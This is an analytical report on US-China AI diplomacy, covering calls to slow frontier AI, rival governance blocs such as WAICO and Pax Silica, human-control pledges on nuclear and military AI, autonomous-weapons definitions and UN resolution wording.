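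If Washington offered Mallaby's exchange, lifting the controls in return for a safety agreement, Chinese officials could say that the controls had been leverage all along. If it refused ever to discuss the controls, they could say that nothing China did on safety would satisfy the Americans. Washington could avoid some of this criticism by stating in advance which danger each control addresses and what evidence would justify relaxing it.

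### Calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow the improvement of its most advanced models so that safety research could keep up. As a first step, he promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to its employees' access. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised the same access at his company, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

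According to OhmyNews, Amodei argued in the essay that the United States could slow down only by as much as its lead over China allowed, because beyond that point projects linked to the Communist Party would move ahead. He therefore wanted Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also called for action against chip smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres and unauthorised distillation. Altman and Musk endorsed the slower pace but did not publicly endorse these measures.

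Suppose American laboratories are eight months ahead. On Amodei's reasoning, they can spend up to eight months on extra safety work before Chinese laboratories catch up, or up to a year if stricter chip controls lengthen the lead to a year. Seen from Beijing, American companies would decide how far to slow down and could speed up again whenever they liked, while China would lose the chips either way. Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", so he was asking for help from a country he proposed to restrict further.

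On 14 September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the essay, including both the call to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. In Xinhua's Chinese text, Guo Jiakun replied that confrontation, vicious competition and 散播各种威胁叙事 ("spreading all kinds of threat narratives") would only disrupt global AI governance and were in nobody's interest. The English version quoted by KPBS uses "fearmongering" for the Chinese phrase.

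The Chinese phrase translated as "fearmongering" can refer to stories about the threat from AI or the threat from China, and the reporter's question had raised both. Chinese officials have complained for decades about the "China threat theory" (中国威胁论), so Guo probably had the second meaning at least partly in mind. An English reader could easily miss this and take the word as a denial that AI is dangerous. Guo did not mention speed, so he neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. The next day he added that no single country or company could solve the problem and that it needed "true multilateralism".

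Chinese state media were less careful. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) cites an expert who called Amodei's remarks "hostile" and "groundless". NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes a Global Times editorial that accused him of using safety to preserve an American monopoly. The editorial's one argument about safety was that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control" worldwide. This is plausible, since laboratories cut off from one another may repeat the same mistakes, but Global Times gave no example.

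Trump saw nearly the opposite danger in the same proposal. On 13 September, he said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the risks, and that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he called the demands for government action to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States. Amodei shared some of that fear, telling CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

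Global Times saw the essay's proposal as a plan to hold China back, while Trump saw it as a way for China to win, because they were reacting to different parts of it. If American companies slowed down and nothing else changed, China would gain. If Washington also cut off more of China's chips, China could lose more than it gained. Supporters of either view could therefore understand the essay correctly and still dislike it.

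The Center for American Progress, a research organisation in Washington, argued that key groups might not take up coordinated pacing until at least one government treated it as possible. Each government would also need a way to check whether the other country's laboratories had slowed. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could report on those two companies, but this would reassure Beijing only if it trusted the evaluators. They would also tell Washington nothing about laboratories in China.

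## "Governance", "development" and "for all": how Chinese proposals are heard in Washington

When Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay by calling for "true multilateralism", he was using language that Beijing has applied to AI since 2023. Its main phrases are a central role for the United Nations, equal rights to develop AI, opposition to "exclusive groups", open source, and AI for all. Few people would object to these in the abstract, but American officials tend to hear a plan to constrain the leading country and win over the others, and some passages in the Chinese texts support that reading.

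Most of the phrases come from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a list of principles that Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before. The drafters can hardly have been responding to that rule, but an earlier round of controls had been in force for a year. Beijing followed the Initiative with a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, and Xi returned to the same themes in Shanghai a year later.

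### The United Nations and "global governance"

At the Security Council on 24 September 2025, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported "a central role" for the UN in governing AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The stated reason is that AI affects every country. The UN also suits Beijing's interests, because China has a veto in the Security Council and can often count on developing countries in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote. The United States, whose companies build the strongest models, has more to lose from rules written by a majority.

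Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke immediately after Ma and said the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He preferred to rely on the freedom of citizens, cooperation between statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". Later, in New Delhi, he left out the international bodies and said "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams).

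Trump took the same position in China, telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). "Globalist" is a term of abuse in American politics for people accused of putting international institutions above their own country. Interfax-Ukraine's headline on the speech used only "global regulation", which loses the insult. Trump also acknowledged risks in the speech, calling AI "almost completely good" but saying it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

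"Centralized control" poorly describes what the Initiative proposes. Most of its "governance" (治理, *zhili*) consists of national laws, ethical reviews, risk-based testing and exchanges of information. Beijing wants countries to respect differences between their policies and make decisions by consensus, so an international body couldn't impose a rule on Washington. The closest the Initiative comes to central authority is a clause supporting UN discussions on "an international institution to govern AI", but it doesn't specify that institution's powers.

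Kratsios had a stronger case when he warned that AI could reinforce "systems of political control". The Initiative asks companies to obey the laws of every country they sell to, and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". China makes chatbots pass political tests, so such rules would protect its censorship as well as its independence. A Chinese position paper of July 2026 calls the underlying principle "digital sovereignty", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

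Washington also uses the language of sovereignty. Kratsios offered partners "sovereign AI ecosystems" built with American technology. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that a July 2025 executive order set out to spread American technologies, standards and governance models worldwide and secure continued American dominance. The administration therefore objects to international bodies governing AI, but is happy for other countries to adopt American rules.

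### "Equal rights" and "exclusive groups"

Under the Initiative, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The Chinese word for "develop" is 发展 (*fazhan*). It is also the word for economic development, and it appears in the "right to development" that Wang Yi invoked in May 2026. An American engineer may read this as the right to build a model, which nobody disputes, while a Chinese diplomat can mean a country's right to advance.

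Americans who see a complaint about export controls in this passage are right. Beijing goes on to oppose both "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Ma was more explicit at the Security Council, where he criticised "high fences around a small yard", a reference to the Biden administration's slogan for strict controls on a few technologies. He named no country, but he clearly meant the United States. China dominates the supply of rare earths, and its own curbs on them could equally be called unilateral coercive measures.

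### Open source

The Initiative calls for AI technologies to be publicly available "under open-source terms", and Xi repeated the call in Shanghai in July 2026. In practice this often means open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A poorer country can then use a strong model without paying an American company for each request or asking anyone's permission.

China has a commercial reason to favour this. Its companies offer many of the leading open-weight models, and every foreign developer who builds on one adds to their influence. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* cites analysts who told Reuters that Beijing was using cheap open models, access and training to build a coalition. American critics also see a security problem. Amodei argued that Chinese models could help with biological and cyber attacks, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, a blog post on the American response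 to China's AI diplomacy.

The Initiative gives some support to the security objection, because it asks for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and that always remains under human control. A developer who has released a model's weights cannot recall them or watch what every user does with them. The Initiative does not explain how to reconcile open release with these requirements.

Americans disagree about this. AI Central reports that in July 2026, 179 start-ups asked the White House to preserve access to Chinese open-weight models. China's position is also unsettled. A Reuters report in The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* found that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models. If Beijing imposes them, it will find it much harder to present openness as a principle.

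### What "for all" translates

The Chinese word behind "AI for all" is usually 普惠 (*puhui*), which means bringing benefits to everyone. In the official English version of *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi asks how to realise "AI for all" while the divide keeps widening. The Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), uses *puhui* there. *Puhui* concerns who benefits, whereas the English phrase could also suggest that everyone should have access to every system, or a say in how it works.

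Xi attached specific offers to the phrase, including 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers are useful and would also introduce foreign officials and engineers to Chinese technology. That is a normal aim of foreign aid, and the American programme to export complete packages of AI technology has a similar aim.

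In the English version of the speech, Xi wanted to "recognize the important role of the United Nations", whereas Ma had called that role "central" ten months earlier. In the Chinese version, Xi asked countries to make the UN's important role (重要作用) effective, which is more active than recognizing it. Dropping "central" would be weak evidence of a change in policy on its own, but it is stronger evidence because Xi also celebrated a new international organisation outside the UN in the same speech.

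### Two clubs for AI

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization a year earlier. Xi promoted it in November 2025 as a way to make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The Arabic news site Arab48 reported that the founders included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Membership had reached 38 by August.

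WAICO, based in Shanghai, is meant to promote cooperation and governance, with particular attention to developing countries. Its founding agreement has made Chinese set phrases into treaty language for dozens of governments. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the agreement aims for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", the same three adjectives that the Chinese readout from Geneva used in 2024. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that it also commits members to broad consultation and joint contribution for mutual benefit, wording that closely follows another formula in the Initiative.

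Americans who suspect that Beijing's enthusiasm for the UN is tactical can point out that China promised to support discussions on an institution within the UN framework, then founded one outside it. Beijing can answer that the agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended the launch and, according to Xinhua, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. His attendance shows that he did not see it as an attack on the UN, although he would have had reasons to attend even if he had doubts.

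The American-led group, Pax Silica, is older and concerned with supply. It began on 12 December 2025, when the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore signed a declaration on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. About two dozen countries now belong to it. The State Department's aims, as quoted in Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI*, include reducing "coercive dependencies" and enabling "aligned nations" to deploy AI at scale. Neither government names the other when it complains of coercion, but "coercive dependencies" refers chiefly to Chinese minerals, and "coercive measures" in the Chinese Initiative chiefly to American chip controls.

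Some Indian commentators saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment. India joined anyway, in February 2026. Beijing sees Pax Silica as the kind of exclusive group it opposed in 2023. The State Department made that criticism easier in August by drafting a letter to 35 governments that had signed a related American statement on AI. The draft warned them that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which saw the draft, could not establish when Washington would send it or whether officials would change it first.

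Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied by objecting to "forcing countries to take sides or creating bloc confrontation on AI", according to *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026). In November the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The invitation appeared in the People's Daily, whose readers are mainly Chinese, a few days before Trump again rejected international regulation. It required little of Beijing, but it let Chinese officials say that their group was open to everyone.

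Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups when the letter leaked. Its government hoped that Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and high-tech manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Its president also praised China's leadership at the WAICO launch. AI Central argues that the two memberships don't formally conflict, because Pax Silica covers minerals and hardware and WAICO covers standards and training. But an American official told Reuters that it was hard to be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

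### "Like-minded", "democratic values" and "trusted"

Western governments also use phrases that sound better to insiders than to outsiders. In September 2025, Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* described Washington as preferring to work with "like-minded nations" rather than through the UN. Those who use the term mean that governments with similar laws and interests can agree faster. A government outside the group may notice that the members decided who was like-minded before they discussed any particular AI policy.

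"Democratic values" is harder to interpret. China accepted the term in 2019, when it and the other G20 members adopted AI principles taken from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The 2023 Initiative also lists democracy among humanity's "common values". Beijing says its own system is democratic, so the phrase excludes China only if someone else defines it. When Americans use the phrase to name a group of countries, as Anthropic did in urging democracies to keep their lead, a state outside the group may conclude that nothing it did about AI safety would gain it entry.

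"Trusted partners" avoids the question of political systems but leaves unclear who decides which countries are trusted, and on what grounds. The European Commission spoke of "trusted allies and partners" when it joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. Membership only loosely matches whether a country is a democracy. Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state with minerals, is a member, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes criticism of the group for leaving out Canada and Mexico. An excluded government could reasonably conclude that "trusted" mostly means useful and willing to align with Washington.

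### How developing countries hear both sides

Several developing countries described their fears at the Security Council meeting where Ma and Kratsios spoke. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned of a "technological dependency syndrome" and of "digital colonialism", particularly in Africa, because outsiders often control the technology and the data. He wanted African institutions to lead. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and he rejected the continent's use as a "lab rat" for new technologies.

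None of them dismissed safety. Mohamud called for clear global standards, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Musa Kabba, wanted rules that would hold governments and companies accountable. Kabba also objected that a few countries and companies control both the development of AI and its regulation. Countries that have not yet built much AI may suspect that safety rules written by those few will keep them from building more.

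American policy has given them grounds for this. The January 2025 chip rule limited sales to most countries, partly in the name of security. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, again citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The restriction lasted about eighteen days, according to AI Central. A hospital or ministry abroad relying on those models would have learned that Washington could cut off its access.

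"Capacity-building", the UN term for helping poorer countries acquire skills and infrastructure, has a similar problem. It can leave a country able to run its own systems or only to operate someone else's. Kabba asked for technology transfer as well as training. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, praised China's work on capacity-building at the UN but warned against "new forms of dependency" and said AI must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly. Mohamud's complaint would apply equally to a Chinese centre that teaches only Chinese models and to an American "sovereign" package that needs American chips and approval. A recipient could judge either offer by whether it could keep the system running if the supplier withdrew.

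### Text or sponsor

The Initiative's text clearly supports American suspicion of "equal rights" and "exclusive groups", since it does argue against export controls. The American response to "AI for all" depends more on who uses the phrase. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, used it while chairing the Security Council meeting, and Washington welcomed his country into Pax Silica less than three months later.

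The rejection of "global governance" cannot be mainly a reaction to China, because Americans give Western allies the same answer. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen the day before Trump's speech that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk". The Stimson Center noted that Kratsios's position in 2025 differed in tone from earlier American statements. The American government had changed, while Beijing had been making broadly the same proposals since 2023.

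Washington seems to object more to WAICO's sponsor than to its text. The draft letter, as Reuters quoted it, cited conflicting "expectations" but identified no clause in the WAICO agreement that a Pax Silica member would break by signing. There may be one, or Washington may fear where membership will lead. The 35 governments could find out by asking which obligations conflict.

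## "Human control": the commitment both sides have repeated

Presidents of both the United States and China have agreed that people must keep control of at least some decisions, even though Washington rejects "global governance" of AI and Beijing objects to American restrictions. The most precise version of this commitment comes from Joe Biden's last meeting with Xi Jinping, in Lima on 16 November 2024, and covers only nuclear weapons. Later versions cover much more, but it is less clear what they require.

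### The Lima sentence

According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi agreed on "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The readout also said both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the point about nuclear weapons, and describes the step as the first of its kind between the two countries.

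American officials had wanted such a commitment for some time. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

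Progress with Beijing was slow. Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, press reports predicted a pledge on AI in nuclear command, but the meeting produced only a plan for a dialogue. Asia Financial reports that the Geneva talks of May 2024 were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. Two months later, China suspended its separate arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The Lima sentence therefore came when the two governments were barely discussing nuclear weapons.

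By early 2024, experts brought together by Brookings and Tsinghua for unofficial talks had already agreed that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. For AI-enabled weapons in general, they agreed only on "appropriate human oversight or control", which leaves open how much control is enough. The nuclear agreement shows that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle before Xi did, but not that the negotiators took their wording from the talks.

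Neither government has published its drafts, so it is unclear who proposed the final sentence or what the other side changed. One clue is a text that China declined to endorse two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul. It called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while "informing" would also cover the software that detects incoming missiles and recommends a response. This is weak evidence because the Seoul text dealt with many other subjects and Beijing did not publicly name this clause as its reason.

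### Why both governments could accept it

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not ban any system or mention chips, and both countries can keep using AI to plan operations, analyse intelligence and watch for an attack. It does not need inspectors, because both governments already have strong reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war. A US president would not want to give up sole authority over a launch, and the Chinese Communist Party insists on strict command of its armed forces.

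It also matched what each government already claimed to do. The American policy dated from 2022. China had asked in a 2021 position paper for weapon systems to remain under human control, and Xi's 2023 Initiative applied the same principle to AI as a whole. Neither leader had to defend a concession at home. In terms of Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, the conflict of interest was close to zero, so each side could believe the other without a costly signal.

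These features also limit what the sentence achieves. Suppose software combines radar and satellite data and warns a president that 200 missiles will arrive in twelve minutes. The president has no time to check the warning and orders a counterattack, but the warning is false. A human made the decision, so the Lima commitment was kept, although the software supplied nearly everything the president knew.

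That danger may grow as forces become larger and readier to fire. Asia Financial reports that the Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. A force that can launch quickly lets its commanders act on a warning before any weapon has landed.

The commitment was still worth having. Dean's appeal shows that Washington did not take China's agreement for granted, even if it suspected Chinese practice was similar. Officials in either country can now cite their own president if a general proposes to automate a launch. A month after Lima, Congress also made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

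### From nuclear weapons to "any military decision"

Trump and Xi discussed human control in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the American account went far beyond nuclear weapons. It came from the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who spoke to the television channel CNBC the next day. His words, with "SI" for AI, appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, while Xinhua published the Chinese readout. Set beside the Lima sentence, the versions differ both in what people must do and in which decisions they must do it for:

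| Version | What it requires | What it covers | Who put it on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | Human control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Xi in Shenzhen, 2026 | Human control, "always" (始终) | AI in general | Xinhua, as Xi's own words |
| Bessent, 2026 | Humans "always be involved" | "any military decisions that SI makes" | Bessent, on television |
| Bessent, same interview | AI not "autonomous" | "major military actions" | Bessent, on television |
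| Bessent, same interview | "a human being involved" | The launch of a "major military operation" | Bessent, on television |

Bessent's statements are not quite consistent. Taken literally, the broadest would rule out defences both navies have used for years, such as ship-mounted guns that can fire on an incoming missile automatically because a sailor would react too slowly. He probably did not mean that. The narrower statements would allow such guns, but only because firing one is not a "major" action.

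"Involved" is also weaker than "in control". A commander who approves a software-generated list of 80 targets is involved, even if he spends only ten seconds on each.

Xi's sentence on AI comes at the end of a paragraph in the Chinese readout, after mentions of Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. He called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua did not mention weapons or armed forces in this passage. According to the readout, Trump favoured cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. The readout's list of what the two sides had agreed included a plan of action for their relationship of "constructive strategic stability", but did not include AI or human control.

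The Chinese readout is weak confirmation of Bessent's account. It isn't a denial either, since Xinhua published it a day before his interview. Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" at the White House in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows. The Chinese embassy in Washington repeated his Shenzhen sentence on the day of the meeting, according to ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. Chinese officials would probably have used this wording whether or not the two presidents had talked about weapons. Someone who reads it alongside Bessent's account can easily add the word "military" without noticing.

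Trump's own accounts were about AI in general. He told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimal limits would be good, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the White House on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

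The most important terms in both versions therefore remain undefined. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The accounts also leave open whether a cyberattack is a military action, whether choosing targets is a separate decision from launching the operation, and whether a person can satisfy the rule by approving a system months before it fires.

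A nuclear launch would be a major military action, so Bessent's version should include the Lima commitment, but he did not say so. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) quotes him on a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, which he treated as a separate matter. Vladimir Putin's presence in Shenzhen gave the leaders a chance to repeat the Lima sentence with Russia. The three leaders' joint declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and the summary in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists no commitment on AI.

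Both countries are also building the kind of weapons the understanding would cover. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills to preserve human accountability in such systems have not passed. China's armed forces have made "intelligentised" warfare (智能化战争) an official goal. These developments give officers on each side a reason to ask what the other has agreed to give up, though none of them breaks a promise to keep humans involved.

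### The older dispute over autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed these questions in Geneva since 2014 under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. An autonomous weapon usually means one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Governments disagree mostly about what people must be able to do before and after activation.

Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Broadly, it requires a person to understand how a weapon behaves, know enough about the target and its surroundings, have time to step in, and answer for the result. The phrase has no agreed definition, and supporters differ over whether a person must approve every attack. UN Secretary-General António Guterres goes further and wants a ban. In November 2026 he called autonomous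 weapons politically unacceptable, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026).

The United States has preferred the term "judgement". A Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement before launch, by choosing the weapon, the place and the kind of target, without controlling what happens afterwards. American diplomats argue that the appropriate level depends on the circumstances, since a gun defending a ship and a drone searching for targets over a city require different human roles. Critics reply that letting a military decide for itself what is appropriate restrains it very little.

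China uses the word "control" but has proposed to prohibit only a very narrow class of weapons. In papers submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills or injures regardless of conditions and targets.
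- It can learn on its own and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

Analysts generally take this to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. Few commanders would want such a weapon, because it would endanger their own troops as well. The 2022 paper calls other autonomous weapons acceptable if they always remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and their use complies with the law of war. In 2018 China also said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but did not extend this to developing them.

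Chinese delegates have complained that "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" are too general. The complaint is fair, although Xi's "human control" is no more precise.

### A drone that its operator can recall

A hypothetical drone patrols a square ten kilometres wide for two hours. Its software recognises air-defence radars, selects one and sends the drone diving into it without anyone's approval. An operator watches the video and can call the drone back until the last few seconds.

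The American directive defines this as an autonomous weapon despite the recall button, but does not prohibit it. The commander exercised judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Senior officials would normally have to review the weapon before development and again before deployment.

The recall button matters much more under the Chinese papers. People can stop the drone, so it does not belong in the unacceptable class. It also looks for one type of target instead of attacking everything, and its design does not require it to learn on its own. China could call it acceptable as long as its use complied with the law of war.

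Whether the operator has meaningful control depends on his working conditions. If he had one drone, a clear picture and twenty seconds' warning before each dive, many supporters of meaningful control would probably be satisfied. If he had fifty drones and two seconds' warning, he could not make much use of the button. The strictest supporters would reject both arrangements because nobody approves each target.

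If the enemy jams the radio link, the American directive could still allow the attack, provided that the drone stays within the limits its commander set. The drone would fail the Chinese papers' test for an acceptable weapon, because nobody could suspend it any longer. But it would still lack some of the five features of an unacceptable weapon, and the papers do not explain how to treat a weapon that fits neither category. Most supporters of meaningful human control would say that the operator no longer had such control, unless the limits on area, time and target were very tight.

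Under Bessent's wording, a human was involved because a person launched the drone. An attack on one radar may not be a "major" action. A strike by 300 such drones on a country's whole air-defence network surely would be, but a person would have ordered that too. His rule would restrict these weapons only if it required human involvement in choosing each target, and he did not say that it did. Under Xi's wording, the recall button seems to provide "human control" while the link works, but he did not indicate what should happen when the link fails.

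### Who has signed the summit texts

At three international summits on the responsible use of military AI, governments have tried to turn these principles into texts that many countries can endorse, but none of the texts is binding.

| Summit and text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023: Call to Action | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024: Blueprint for Action | 61 countries | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
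| A Coruña, February 2026: Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 countries attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text was general. Its signatories promised to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI. A promise of human responsibility is easier to accept than one of human control, because a government can hold a commander responsible for a weapon he could not stop. The Seoul text was more detailed and included the long sentence on nuclear weapons. China did not endorse the text. The American position changed between Seoul and A Coruña, after Trump returned to office.

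Washington also has its own Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed but China has not. An early version, from February 2023, contained the commitment to human control over actions that inform and carry out nuclear decisions. The version Washington formally launched that November omitted it, even though only countries willing to join an American text would be endorsing it. The commitment later reappeared in Seoul.

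### Votes in the General Assembly

Votes at the United Nations show a similar change in American policy. In December 2023, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which stressed the need to address the concerns these weapons raise. The United States voted for it and China abstained. A year later, only Russia and North Korea voted against a resolution on AI in the military domain. But the United States voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

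In November 2025, the Assembly's committee on disarmament held the vote closest in subject to the Lima commitment. By 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, it adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it. A country could oppose the resolution and still want humans to control missile launches, as the United States had affirmed only a year earlier. These systems also carry warnings, intelligence and orders, so the resolution covered parts of nuclear decision-making that the Lima sentence had not addressed. It also came from the United Nations, where the Trump administration had objected to international control of AI two months before.

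## How United Nations and summit texts are worded so that rivals can sign

In 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on AI that the other had drafted. The General Assembly adopted the American-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI on 21 March, and the Chinese-led text on capacity-building in poorer countries on 1 July, both without a vote. Such resolutions are recommendations with no legal force.

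### The American text of March 2024

American diplomats circulated a first draft in December 2023. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reports that the draft condemned any misuse of AI that undermined peace and human rights, and called for "human decision-making alternatives" for people harmed by an AI system. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, hoped to win over all 193 member states and personally approached her Chinese counterpart, Zhang Jun.

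According to SecurityWeek, an American official said the talks took about three months, including 42 hours of negotiations and hundreds of hours with individual countries. The UN General Assembly's resulting *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is milder than the draft Axios described. It recognises that improper or malicious use of AI poses risks, but does not condemn anyone. It now lists human alternatives as one option alongside "effective redress", to be offered "where appropriate and relevant". One passage still firmly calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law.

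Developing countries also obtained changes. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), they asked for the text to mention threats to jobs and to name electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access. The final text has a clause on labour markets and refers more loosely to "digital infrastructure connectivity".

China was not among the 55 sponsors listed on the 11 March draft, but it had joined by the day of adoption. Neither government has published what China asked for, so nobody outside the talks can tell which changes, if any, were made to win its support.

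### The Chinese text of July 2024

China held four rounds of consultations on its resolution, according to China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The first sponsors, listed in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), included Cuba, Iran and Syria. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were among the few countries on the first lists for both resolutions. The Chinese text had over 140 sponsors, including the United States, by the time the Assembly adopted it.

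Earlier drafts are not public, but Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 shows what Beijing says when it does not need American agreement. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) covers the same subjects in softer terms:

- The Initiative claimed "equal rights" to develop AI. The resolution refers to "equal opportunities" and adds that countries should respect intellectual property.
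- The Initiative opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The resolution expresses concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter, which each government can apply to the other.
- The Initiative called for open-source AI. The resolution mentions the benefits of open software and models, but also their potential risks.
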